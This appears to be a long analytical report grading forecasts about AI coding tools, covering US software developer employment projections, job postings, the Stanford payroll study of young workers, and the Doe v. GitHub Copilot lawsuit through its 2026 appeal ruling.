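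The newest edition takes some account of AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists computer and mathematical jobs among the four areas where the Bureau concentrated its AI-related changes, and says the Bureau's research covered agents. It doesn't give the size of the effect on developers, so AI may or may not explain the drop from 16% to 10%.

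### Checking the projections against the counts

The 2031 and 2032 deadlines are years away, but a projection of steady growth also implies a figure for every year in between. If the Bureau projects growth of G over ten years, the growth it implies after t years is:

(1 + G)^(t/10) − 1

Growth of 25% over ten years implies about 9% after four, slightly less than four-tenths of 25%, because growth compounds. The newest official count is 1,717,800 software developers in 2025.

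| Projection | Years elapsed by 2025 | Growth implied by 2025 | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–31 | 4 | 9.7% | 20.5% |
| 2022–32 | 3 | 7.1% | 7.7% |

Employment grew twice as fast as the first projection implied, and almost exactly as fast as the second implied. The difference comes from a single year, 2021 to 2022, when the number of developers rose by 11.8% during the hiring boom that followed the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2022) had warned that 2021 was an unusually low starting point for many occupations, and that remote work could bring lasting extra demand for computer jobs.

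Growth has slowed since then, to about 3% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 1.4% in 2025. If it now follows the newest projection, there will be about 1.82 million developers in 2031, slightly above the first projection, and 1.84 million in 2032, about 8% below the second. The second projection is therefore more likely to be wrong, although it looks the most accurate today.

Part of the growth may also come from changes in job titles. Appalachian State University's *Demand Growing Again for CompSci Majors*, a summary for students, attributes much of the projected decline in occupations such as computer programmer to people moving into occupations such as software developer. This can't account for most of the increase, because even if all 121,200 programmers of 2024 had become developers, they would have filled less than half of the 291,900 developer jobs added between 2021 and 2025. Lemire (2026),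 in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, found that developers also made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, so population growth doesn't explain all of the increase either.

The Bureau's forecasts look much less accurate when jobs are counted by industry. The 2022–32 edition projected that employment in computer systems design, which includes many consulting and contract-programming firms, would grow by 19.3% from 2.46 million. Pallás (2026) reports in the blog post *Good Night, and Good Luck* that the industry peaked at 2.48 million jobs in March 2023 and had 2.36 million in September 2026. That is 4% below its 2022 level, whereas steady growth towards the projection would have taken it to about 2.64 million.

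Both counts can be right. Only 29% of developers work in that industry, and it employs many people who aren't developers. The industry count also covers most of 2026, when many more programmers were using agents, while the count of developers stops at 2025.

### Pay

If AI had made programmers much less valuable to employers, their pay should have fallen behind other workers'. These are median annual wages, meaning half of workers earn more.

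| Occupation | May 2021 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | $120,730 | $135,980 | +12.6% |
| Computer programmers | $93,000 | $100,390 | +7.9% |
| Software testers | $98,220 | $104,300 | +6.2% |
| All occupations | $45,760 | $50,980 | +11.4% |

Developers' pay grew slightly faster than the average worker's. Programmers and testers, whose work is more routine, fell behind, as one would expect if the tools replace routine coding and testing first. This would also happen if the better-paid programmers moved into developer jobs. US consumer prices rose by about 19% over the same four years, so the median wage lost buying power in all four groups. Lemire looked at average pay instead and found it slightly up for developers, at about $148,000, with a rise among the highest earners too.

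### The slump in job postings

Counts of job advertisements did more than any other figures to persuade people that AI was destroying programming jobs. Pallás charted the job site Indeed's index of US software postings, which is set to 100 on 1 February 2020. The index peaked at about 230 on 28 February 2022 and then fell by around 70%. Employment in computer systems design fell only 5% from its own peak.

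Postings can collapse while employment hardly changes because postings reflect new hiring, and a company that stops hiring still has most of its staff a year later. The Bureau expects about 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers over the next decade. Only about 18,500 of those come from job growth, and the rest replace people who leave. Postings are also an imperfect measure of hiring. A company can fill several jobs from one advertisement, and Greenhouse, a recruiting software firm, estimated that 18–22% of the postings on its platform were "ghost jobs" that nobody meant to fill.

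There are four main explanations for the slump of 2022 to 2024.

Over-hiring accounts for most of the decline in postings. Companies hired far more programmers than usual during the pandemic, and a fall in postings from 230 back to their pre-pandemic level of 100 would only have undone that. That fall makes up about three-quarters of the whole decline. But postings kept falling well below 100, so something else must have held them down.

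The second explanation is interest rates. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, began raising rates on 16 March 2022, about two weeks after the peak, and took them from 0.08% to 5.33% in roughly a year and a half. Companies pay to build software now and earn the money back later, so higher rates make new projects less worthwhile. Suppose a project costs $1 million today and will bring in $1.2 million in five years. At 0.08%, that future income is worth almost the full $1.2 million now. At 5.33%, it is worth about $930,000, so the company would lose money by hiring people to build it. The timing fits well, but because the first increase came after the peak, it can explain the peak only if companies expected it.

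The effect of a tax change is harder to assess. From 2022, US companies could no longer deduct developers' salaries as a research cost in the year they paid them, and had to spread the deduction over five years. A startup that spent all of its $1 million in sales on developers made no profit, but it could deduct at most $200,000 in the first year. It therefore owed the 21% federal tax on at least $800,000, a bill of at least $168,000 that it might not have had the money to pay. Congress reversed the rule in July 2025. Pallás found no serious study of its effect on hiring, and postings had started to recover some months before the reversal, so the rule was probably a contributing factor but not the main one.

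AI came too late to explain the first half of the slump in software job postings. Copilot didn't go on sale until almost four months after the peak, and by the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, postings were already 39% below the peak, which was 53% of the total fall. AI could have contributed to the second half, along with interest rates that were still rising. But postings then partly recovered in the period when the tools improved most. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that software postings rose almost 15% from late February 2025, when Claude Code launched, while postings of all kinds fell 7%. Software postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

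Software postings recovered between May 2025 and May 2026. Job titles that mention AI accounted for 37% of the growth and senior roles for 71%, with some overlap between the two. Senior roles grew while payroll data show employment falling among the youngest developers. The recovery counts against the claim that AI caused the slump, since much better tools should then have made it worse. AI may still have had a negative effect, because postings might have risen more without it.

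### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | Deadline | Reasoning | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman, 2021: always problems for humans to solve | None | Analogy, interested party | Too vague to score |
| Hacker News commenter, 2021: higher productivity raises demand for programmers | None | Analogy | Too vague to score |
| Bureau, 2022: 26.0% more software developers | 2031 | Extending a trend | Not yet due |
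| Bureau, 2022: 10% fewer computer programmers | 2031 | Extending a trend | Not yet due |
| Bureau, 2023: 25.7% more software developers | 2032 | Extending a trend | Not yet due |
| Welsh, 2023: programming shrinks to a few specialized occupations | 2030 | From a task to a whole job, interested party | Not yet due |
| Mostaque, April 2023: AI replaces programmers | April 2028 | From a task to a whole job, interested party | Not yet due |
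| Mostaque, July 2023: India's outsourced coders up to level three gone | July 2025 | From a task to a whole job, interested party | Wrong |

Mostaque's forecast about India is the only one whose deadline has passed. He said programming jobs at India's outsourcing firms would be "gone" in two years at most. In August 2026, more than a year after that deadline, Bennett and colleagues ran their coding trial with 6,806 employees of a single large Indian IT company. The trial doesn't show how many jobs the outsourcing firms have cut, but it suggests that the jobs are not gone.

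His five-year forecast has 16 months left, but the United States alone had 1.7 million software developers in 2025, and the number was still rising. Only his qualified version, about traditional coders, has a realistic chance of coming true, and it is too vague to be a forecast of employment.

The Hacker News commenter was closer to right than the grade suggests, because the number of developers rose after the tools arrived, as the commenter predicted. But more than half of the increase since 2021 came in the first year, when Copilot was a preview or had just gone on sale, so higher productivity from the tools can't have caused that part.

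Welsh's date is harder to dismiss than Mostaque's, because agents now do much of what Welsh expected of the AI in his future team. For his forecast to come true, the number of developers must fall sharply within four years, and the official count would be slow to show such a fall. The Bureau plans to publish its 2026–36 projections in 2027, with 2026, the first full year in which coding agents were in everyday use, as the base year.

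## Forecasts about entry-level programmers

The Bureau counts developers of every age together, so the total can rise while beginners find it harder to get a first job. Beginners are too small a group to change the total much. At the firms tracked by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, people aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of all jobs in November 2022. If they held a similar share of developer jobs, cutting their number by a fifth would lower the total by about 1.5%, or roughly one year's growth at the 2025 pace.

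### What forecasters expected for beginners

Some forecasters thought AI would make it easier to become a programmer. In 2021, Chen and colleagues wrote that code generation could allow a wider range of people to move into programming. In 2023, Peng and colleagues found that the less experienced freelancers in their study seemed to gain most from Copilot, and wrote that this showed promise for helping people start careers in software.

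The best support for this view came from a study of customer-support agents. *Generative AI at Work* (2023), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, followed more than 5,000 agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant solved 14% more problems per hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved by about a third, while the most experienced barely improved. The assistant seemed to pass on the habits of the best agents, so newcomers learned the job faster. If programming worked the same way, companies could get useful work from beginners sooner.

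Jason Hong, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed with only part of this in *Using GitHub CoPilot is Like Having a Superpower*, a blog post responding to Welsh's January 2023 essay. He thought language models were bringing closer a world in which anyone could create software, but he wouldn't recommend Copilot to novices because they had too little experience reading and reviewing code to judge its suggestions. Copilot at the time only added code and never suggested removing any, so he expected beginners to end up with a mess. He was most confident that programmers would write less code and spend more time guiding the tool and checking its work, the part of the job that beginners do worst.

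Mostaque made the bluntest pessimistic forecast, that India's outsourced coders would be "gone", though it covered only the lower grades. In May 2025, after the period of the early forecasts, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a broader prediction that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

Much of this disagreement arises because Peng and colleagues measured what a beginner could do with the tool, while Mostaque predicted whether anyone would pay a beginner to do it.

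### The payroll study

The main evidence on beginners' jobs comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026). The three Stanford researchers released the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later with data up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson had earlier found the large gains for new support agents.

1. They took records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers, and kept only the firms that appeared in every month from January 2021. This left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month.
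2. They matched each worker's job title to a standard occupation. About 30% of titles were missing, and where they could, they filled the gap from the same worker's earlier or later records.
3. They gave each occupation its AI exposure rating from *GPTs are GPTs*, using the version based on GPT-4's judgements. Tasks that a model could speed up only with extra software counted half.
4. They ranked the occupations by exposure and divided them into fifths. Software developers, accountants and customer service representatives are in the most exposed fifth, and plumbers, dishwashers and cleaners are in the least exposed.
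5. For each age group and each fifth, they tracked employment relative to November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed fifths fell by about 11%, while in the other three it grew by about 10%. The study's headline figure compares the two:

1 − 0.89/1.10 = 0.19

For every 100 young people who had an exposed job in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, there would have been 110, so the actual number was 19% lower.

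Only 11 of the 21 missing jobs ever existed, so the 19% is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. The other ten were never created, and they count as a loss only if exposed occupations would otherwise have grown as fast as plumbing and cleaning did.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. Across all ages, employment grew 4% in the most exposed fifth and 6% in the whole sample, so the researchers see no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But the gap among young workers has widened since July 2025, when it was 15% by the same measure.

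### Fewer young developers, mainly because of less hiring

The figures above cover all exposed jobs. For software developers alone, the earlier edition of the study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that employment at ages 22 to 25 had dropped nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by September 2025, while employment of older developers kept growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's October 2026 update still shows a large decline for the youngest developers, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for everyone older.

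As with job postings, the decline began too early for AI to explain all of it. It followed a peak in late 2022, more than two years before coding agents arrived.

Employment in an age group can fall because companies hire fewer people or because more people leave. To measure both, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a hire whenever a worker appeared on a firm's payroll who hadn't been there the month before, and a separation whenever a worker disappeared from it. They then divided each 12-month total by the number employed a year earlier. Since 2022, separation rates among young workers have fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If companies had been dismissing young people because of AI, separation rates should have risen in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. The employment gap between these occupations came from differences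 in hiring.

Lower hiring quickly reduces the number of developers aged 22 to 25 even if nobody loses a job, because people leave the group when they turn 26. A company with 100 of these developers, 25 of each age, needs to hire 25 graduates a year to keep that number. If it hires only 20 a year, it will have 95 after one year, 90 after two and 80 after four.

Another possible explanation for this pattern is a general slowdown in hiring. US companies have recently been hiring and dismissing few people in all kinds of jobs, and a slowdown in hiring hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one. It could also hurt young people in exposed jobs more than other young people, because many of those jobs require a degree and so recruit at 22 or later. But the researchers found a similar gap both in occupations that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21,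 so the slowdown is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though it may well have made things worse.

Pay has changed much less than employment. The researchers found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed jobs, though young developers' pay at first grew somewhat faster than older developers' pay. That growth may not mean better pay for beginners, because average pay also rises when companies stop adding people at the bottom of the pay scale.

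### How much of the gap is due to AI

The researchers say their figures describe what happened and don't estimate the effect of AI. Critics have proposed several other explanations, and the researchers test most of them by comparing occupations that are alike in some other respect. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. It covers only firms with records back to 2018.

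| What the comparison allows for | Gap in growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0, could be chance |

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates eight months before ChatGPT came out, so the effects of the two are easier to separate by occupation than by timing. Jobs that depend heavily on interest rates, such as construction jobs, tend to have low AI exposure, and allowing for interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates is imperfect because it comes from rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected industries producing goods. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also concede in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that it doesn't distinguish young workers from old.

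The most damaging objection concerns education, because allowing for it cuts the gap in half. No more than 35% of workers have a degree in any of the least exposed occupations, so the plain comparison is largely between graduate jobs and manual ones. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. The researchers reply that AI may have its effect through education, since language models are best at what schools and textbooks teach. If so, allowing for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. They treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. That seems fair, although the low end is only weakly significant, and in the larger set of firms with records back to 2021 it drops to 6 points and could be due to chance.

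Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young people in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen about 30. By November 2022, the pandemic gain had disappeared and the two groups were back in about the same relative position as before. The other 17 points of the fall came afterwards, and the decline continued after interest rates had stopped rising. That rules out a simple return to normal, but a slower change that began before ChatGPT and has nothing to do with AI could still be responsible for part of the decline.

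**Changes within firms.** One test compares exposed and unexposed young workers at the same firm in the same month, so that trouble affecting a whole firm can't distort the result. Its evidence has weakened for the most exposed fifth, which includes developers. In August 2025 it showed employment in that group falling 11% relative to the least exposed. The researchers have since improved how they assign workers to occupations, and the same test on the newer data shows a 5% fall, which could be chance. The fall for the second most exposed fifth went from 10% to 12%. With looser rules about which firms to include, the falls are 7% for the most exposed fifth and 11% for the second, and neither is likely to be chance.

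In their February 2026 note, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 under the within-firm test. They concluded that other factors were at least partly behind the earlier fall, and they named young software developers as a group whose decline had various causes.

The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a much smaller gap than the payroll data. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth lagged the least exposed by 2.2 points in the survey, which could be chance, and by 13.2 points in the payroll data. Most of the difference between the two sources comes from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services they nearly agree, at 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the payroll data. The researchers attribute part of the mismatch to a 2024 change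 in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. The disagreement weakens the claim about young workers in general more than the claim about the industries where many programmers work.

The payroll sample is also limited because it includes few firms with fewer than ten employees and none founded after January 2021. If beginners are moving to small or new companies, the study counts those moves as job losses. Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) gives some support for this possibility. It reports that, according to universities, most graduates do find work, increasingly at smaller businesses that want help with AI.

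The study's main reason for suspecting AI is that the decline depends on how people use AI. Anthropic's index of the tasks people bring to its model Claude separates requests that hand over a whole task from those in which the person works on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over was more common, by about 10 points for each standard deviation (a typical step between occupations). The effect shrank steadily with age and almost disappeared by 40. Young people's employment didn't fall this way in occupations where joint work was more common, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly there. Interest rates and remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. However, the index covers only Claude's users, and education might explain some of the pattern.

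The researchers also get nearly the same gap when they leave out computer occupations (19.0 points against 19.3 in the 2021 sample). This is good evidence that the pattern is not just a slump in the technology industry, but it doesn't help much to explain the decline among programmers, because the calculation excludes them. Young developers faced the end of the pandemic hiring boom, higher interest rates and the 2022 tax change, in addition to the general problem of exposed occupations. The study doesn't separate how much each of these causes contributed to their 20% decline.

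### Studies with other data

Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They used online résumés and job advertisements from about 285,000 US firms, and treated a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for someone to integrate the technology into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The junior decline again came from slower hiring rather than more departures.

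This design links the decline to firms' adoption of AI, which the payroll study can't do because ADP removes the firms' names. But firms don't adopt AI at random. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may already have been reorganizing or shifting its budget towards senior staff, and the comparison would include the results of those changes in its estimate of AI's effect.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found that AI chatbots had close to zero effect on earnings and hours in Denmark, for beginners as well as experienced workers. The study surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, about whether they used chatbots, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours.

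The difference could come from Denmark's labour institutions or from how the studies measure AI. One uses workers' reports of their own use, and the other uses ratings of occupations. The results also conflict less than the titles suggest, because the payroll study found little effect on pay too. They differ mainly on how many young people have jobs. One Danish study that found a small effect doesn't refute the American pattern, but it is a reason not to assume that the same tools will reduce junior hiring everywhere.

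In a third study, Lambert and Schindler (2026) found that AI exposure explained much less of the decline in junior hiring once they accounted for remote work. Remote work could hurt beginners because they learn by sitting near experienced colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis on their payroll data and found instead that AI exposure mattered more when they included remote work. The difference probably comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements.

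Graduate unemployment is a popular but poor measure of the problem. The Associated Press put it at about 7.1% for recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering, higher than for philosophy or art history, but part of that reflects the huge number of students who enrolled during the coding boom. The payroll figures are a better measure because they count jobs. A larger supply of graduates could push up the unemployment rate, but it wouldn't by itself reduce the number of young developers at work.

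### Why a tool that helps novices most can reduce demand for them

The number of beginners companies want depends partly on how much work there is for beginners to do. The optimists left this out when they reasoned that companies should want more beginners if AI raises beginners' output most. The formula for the total number of jobs, g^(ε − 1), where g is output per worker and ε is the price elasticity of demand, also works for one kind of worker at a time. The table shows a case where juniors and seniors do separate work and AI raises output by 50% for juniors and 10% for seniors.

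| Type of work | Output per person | Jobs if ε = 0.5 | Jobs if ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 1.5 times as much | −18% | +22% |
| Senior | 1.1 times as much | −5% | +5% |

A bigger gain in output has a bigger effect on jobs, but it doesn't determine whether jobs are gained or lost. If companies have only a limited amount of simple work, such as small bug fixes and routine tests, a tool that speeds up juniors most also cuts the most jobs among them.

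The work of junior and senior developers overlaps, which makes things worse for juniors. A senior who once gave a small task to a junior can now give it to an agent. The company then cares whether a junior with AI adds anything to a senior with AI, rather than how much AI improves the junior's work. Productivity trials can't measure what the junior adds, because everyone in them already has the job or the task.

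Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the explanation lies in the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge can be written down, such as the syntax of a language or a standard way to sort a list. Tacit knowledge comes from experience, such as knowing which customer will complain or which part of a system breaks when someone changes it. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge, which AI readily supplies. This can help beginners who lack it, but it can also make them easier to replace. The researchers used a language model to score occupations on both kinds of knowledge from their job descriptions. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations where codified knowledge mattered more, but this link, too, was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for education.

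Training costs add to the problem. A company that hires a beginner pays for months of supervision, and the beginner may leave before the company recovers the money. Beginners used to cover part of the cost by doing simple tasks. If an agent does those tasks for a few dollars, the beginner's whole salary becomes an investment in someone who might leave. Not hiring is also the easiest way to cut staff, since it requires no severance pay and doesn't anger colleagues.

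Customer support provides a direct check on the optimists' argument, because Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond had found the largest gains for novices there. By October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab was reporting noticeable declines in employment for support staff aged 22 to 30 and growth for older staff, much as for developers. Companies hired fewer new support agents even though those agents may well have become a third more productive.

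The argument that AI tools would help entry-level programmers assumed that novices would gain the most and that employers would respond by hiring them. In 2023, only the first assumption had any evidence, and even that was uncertain for programmers, because the productivity trials never established that less experienced programmers gain more.

### Grading the forecasts

| Forecast | Deadline | Reasoning | Grade |
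|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2021: more people able to move into programming | None | From a task to a whole job, interested party | Too vague to score |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023: promise for helping people start software careers | None | From a task to a whole job, interested party | Too vague to score |
| Hong, about 2023: programmers mostly guide, read and review code | "Near future" | Present faults | Borne out |
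| Hong, about 2023: programming unlikely to go away for "at least a decade or two" | About 2033 | Present faults | Not yet due |
| Amodei, 2025: AI could remove half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2030 | Interested party | Not yet due |

The two optimistic forecasts are hedged with "could" and "promise", so no outcome could prove them wrong. Their natural reading is that more beginners would find programming jobs, and so far the opposite has happened in the United States. In the forecasts' favor, far more people now write software without being programmers, which is close to what Hong meant by software that anyone can create, but that isn't a career in software.

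Mostaque was right that junior posts would suffer first, but his forecast for India failed because he badly overestimated the losses. Junior posts fell by a fifth in four years, for several reasons, whereas he had predicted that jobs would be "gone".

Hong did best, though he reasoned from the faults of the 2023 tool. That approach often fails because faults get fixed, as Copilot's habit of only adding code was. His point that someone experienced has to check the result lasted, and the rise of agents made it more important. But his conclusion was about which tools to give novices, and he made no forecast about hiring.

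For Amodei's forecast to come true, entry-level employment would have to fall much faster than it is now. Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, reported in *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications* (June 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had been shrinking by 3.8% a year since ChatGPT came out. At that rate it would take about 18 years to halve.

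## Forecasts of lawsuits and open-source backlash

*Doe v. GitHub*, the main American case about Copilot, began in November 2022, and GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI won the appeal in September 2026. Most of the forecasters had been arguing about whether a company needs a licence to train a model on other people's code. The ruling left that question open, so it can't be used to score their forecasts on it.

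### What the licences require

The lawsuit accused GitHub of ignoring the conditions in open-source licences, above all the duty to credit the author (Authors Alliance, 2022). GitHub offers 13 licences when someone creates a project. Two give up the author's rights, and the other eleven require every copy or derivative work to include the owner's name, a copyright notice and the licence terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2023). The MIT License requires little more. The GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires people who distribute a derivative work to release it under the GPL, so a programmer can't paste GPL code into a project under the MIT License.

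US law calls the author's name, copyright notice and license terms copyright management information (CMI). Copilot's suggestions usually don't include it. Occasionally, the model's output closely matches something in its training data. One programmer in the lawsuit had published a function under the GPL. According to the complaint, when Copilot was given the first few lines of that function, it produced the rest with only a few cosmetic differences in wording.

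Such matches seem to be uncommon in ordinary use. A study of memorization by Carlini and colleagues, which both sides argued over in court, concluded that Copilot "rarely emits memorized code in benign situations". Most memorized output came from prompts containing long excerpts very similar to the training data. The study also found that models memorize more when they are larger, when an example appears many times in the training data, and when the prompt is longer.

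Training the model and reproducing code in its suggestions raise separate legal questions. In the United States, whether training is lawful depends largely on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission. If training is fair use, the code's licence conditions don't restrict it, but a suggestion that copies someone's code could still infringe copyright.

### What people predicted in 2021 and 2022

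In July 2021, Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament who then published as Julia Reda, argued in a blog post that Copilot doesn't infringe copyright. Reda wrote that EU law permits text and data mining of publicly available works, that most of the snippets Copilot reproduces are too short and ordinary for copyright to protect, and that a machine's output isn't a derivative work just because the machine learned from a particular source. Reda also warned open-source programmers not to demand broader copyright, because it would restrict them too.

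The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the nonprofit behind the GPL, was less sure of the law. Later that month it offered to pay for short papers on Copilot. It already objected to Copilot for depending on non-free software, but it asked whether training on public code infringes copyright, how likely the output was to violate the GPL, and how a copyright holder could discover a violation. These were open questions, so there is no forecast to score. Box of Cables' *The GitHub Copilot Lawsuit Threatens Open Source and Human Progress* later claimed that the FSF did not dispute Copilot's legality, but the FSF's questions do not support that claim.

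Matthew Butterick, a lawyer and open-source programmer, made the boldest predictions. In *This copilot is stupid and wants to kill me*, published the week Copilot went on sale in June 2022, he called it mainly "an engine for violating open-source licenses". He argued that users couldn't tell where a suggestion came from or what licence applied, and that Microsoft left them to check. He concluded that the only prudent policy was to reject such tools entirely, and he expected software organizations to do so quickly. If some tried Copilot anyway, he predicted, someone would soon find a giant licence violation and the experiment would "quietly end".

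In June, Butterick was not worried about Copilot's effect on open source because he expected companies to forbid Copilot. By October, when he announced that he was investigating it for a possible lawsuit, he had changed his mind. He predicted that Copilot would keep programmers inside Microsoft's product and away from open-source projects' own pages, bug reports and discussion boards. He thought this would starve the communities that maintain the code over time.

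The failure of his first forecast, that companies would ban Copilot, makes his second more plausible. If they had banned it, few programmers would have drifted away from open-source communities because of it.

### The complaint, and what it left out

*We've filed a lawsuit challenging GitHub Copilot* (Butterick, 2022), published on 3 November 2022, announced a class action by anonymous programmers against GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, on behalf of possibly millions of GitHub users. A second suit followed a week later, and the court combined them. The most important of the complaint's twelve claims were that Copilot broke eleven open-source licences by reproducing code without attribution, and that this also broke section 1202 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids removing copyright management information.

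BakerHostetler's *The Copilot Litigation*, a law firm's summary of the case, notes that the suit has never included a copyright infringement claim. The plaintiffs may have had practical reasons. American authors generally have to register a work before suing for infringement, which many open-source programmers never do, and an infringement claim would have let the companies argue fair use. But leaving it out also removed the most direct way to get a ruling on whether training was legal.

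Not all open-source supporters expected the suit to help. Software Freedom Conservancy's *On the filing of the Class Action Law Suit over GitHub's Copilot* (2022), a statement from a nonprofit that had been campaigning against Copilot, called the problem "dire and important" but stressed how complex the issues were. In *Class action against GitHub Copilot*, Corbet (2022) reported that some in the free-software community welcomed the suit, but he doubted it would lead to good results.

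### How twelve claims became two

Judge Jon Tigar of the federal district court in Northern California ruled on the complaint three times.

| Ruling | Claims in the complaint | Main claims still alive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023 | 12 | Removal of CMI, breach of the licences |
| 3 January 2024 | 8 | Two for breach of contract |
| 24 June 2024 | 3 | Two for breach of contract |

To sue in federal court, a person needs standing, meaning they have suffered or face a real injury. The plaintiffs had shown Copilot reproducing other people's code but not their own, so in 2023 the judge let them seek an order against future copying but no money for past harm. He dismissed most of the other claims but let the plaintiffs rewrite many of them.

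For the next version of their complaint, the plaintiffs prompted Copilot with their own code and included its output. The companies objected that the plaintiffs had manufactured their own injury. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) rejected that argument because someone who tests for unlawful behaviour can still be harmed by it. Three of the five plaintiffs could now seek damages.

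However, the new examples damaged the DMCA claim because they weren't exact copies. The plaintiffs had also written that Copilot's output was often a verbatim copy but "even more often it is a modification". The judge followed earlier decisions that applied section 1202(b) only to identical copies, and dismissed the claim. Under that reading, programmers couldn't use the law against removing copyright management information if Copilot reproduced their code with a few words changed.

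In their last attempt, the plaintiffs cited the Carlini study and a filter that GitHub had introduced in 2022 as evidence that Copilot was likely to produce exact copies. When switched on, the filter compares each suggestion, with about 150 characters of surrounding code, against public code on GitHub and hides matches. The plaintiffs reasoned that GitHub wouldn't need the filter unless Copilot could produce copies. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) rejected this argument because a filter's existence doesn't make copying more likely. It also noted that the plaintiffs had tried to get an exact copy of their own code and failed. This time the judge dismissed the claim for good.

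The main contract claim survived OpenAI's argument that attribution was a condition of the licence and not a promise. When a licence lets people copy a program only if they keep the author's name on it, someone who removes the name loses permission to copy it. OpenAI argued that the author should therefore sue for copyright infringement and not for breach of contract. The judge agreed that the terms were probably conditions, but held that the author can choose either kind of claim.

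### What the appeals court decided

The plaintiffs wanted a higher court to review the requirement of identical copies before the contract claims went to trial. The district court allowed this early appeal, one of the first in a case about AI, on 27 September 2024, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted the appeal on 19 December, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Accepts Appeal In GitHub DMCA AI Case* (2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github* gives the question on appeal as whether section 1202(b) imposes an "identicality" requirement.

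On 16 September 2026, three judges ruled unanimously for the companies in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc.* Judge Eric Miller (2026) wrote the opinion.

The plaintiffs had standing to bring the DMCA claim because they had plausibly alleged a substantial risk that Copilot would reproduce their code without attribution. The companies won on the meaning of the statute.

Under their output theory, the plaintiffs said that Copilot breaks the law when its suggestions reproduce their code without the copyright management information (CMI). The court replied that the statute forbids someone to "remove or alter" CMI, and that Copilot instead creates new works that never contained it. By this reasoning, a person who copies a file and deletes the author's name may break the law, but a person who reads the file and later writes something very similar from memory has not removed any CMI.

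The plaintiffs also wanted to argue an "input theory", that the companies had removed copyright management information (CMI) from the code on its way into the model. The court refused to consider this argument because the plaintiffs had not given enough notice that they meant to pursue it, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. The argument was therefore forfeited, and the court didn't decide whether it was right.

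In the district court, Judge Tigar had tested the output theory by asking how closely the output matched the original. The appeals court instead asked whether anyone had removed copyright management information (CMI) from an existing copy. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting the companies. Its *Doe v. Github* (2026) concedes that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed CMI, and that AI-generated code can lead to copyright or DMCA liability.

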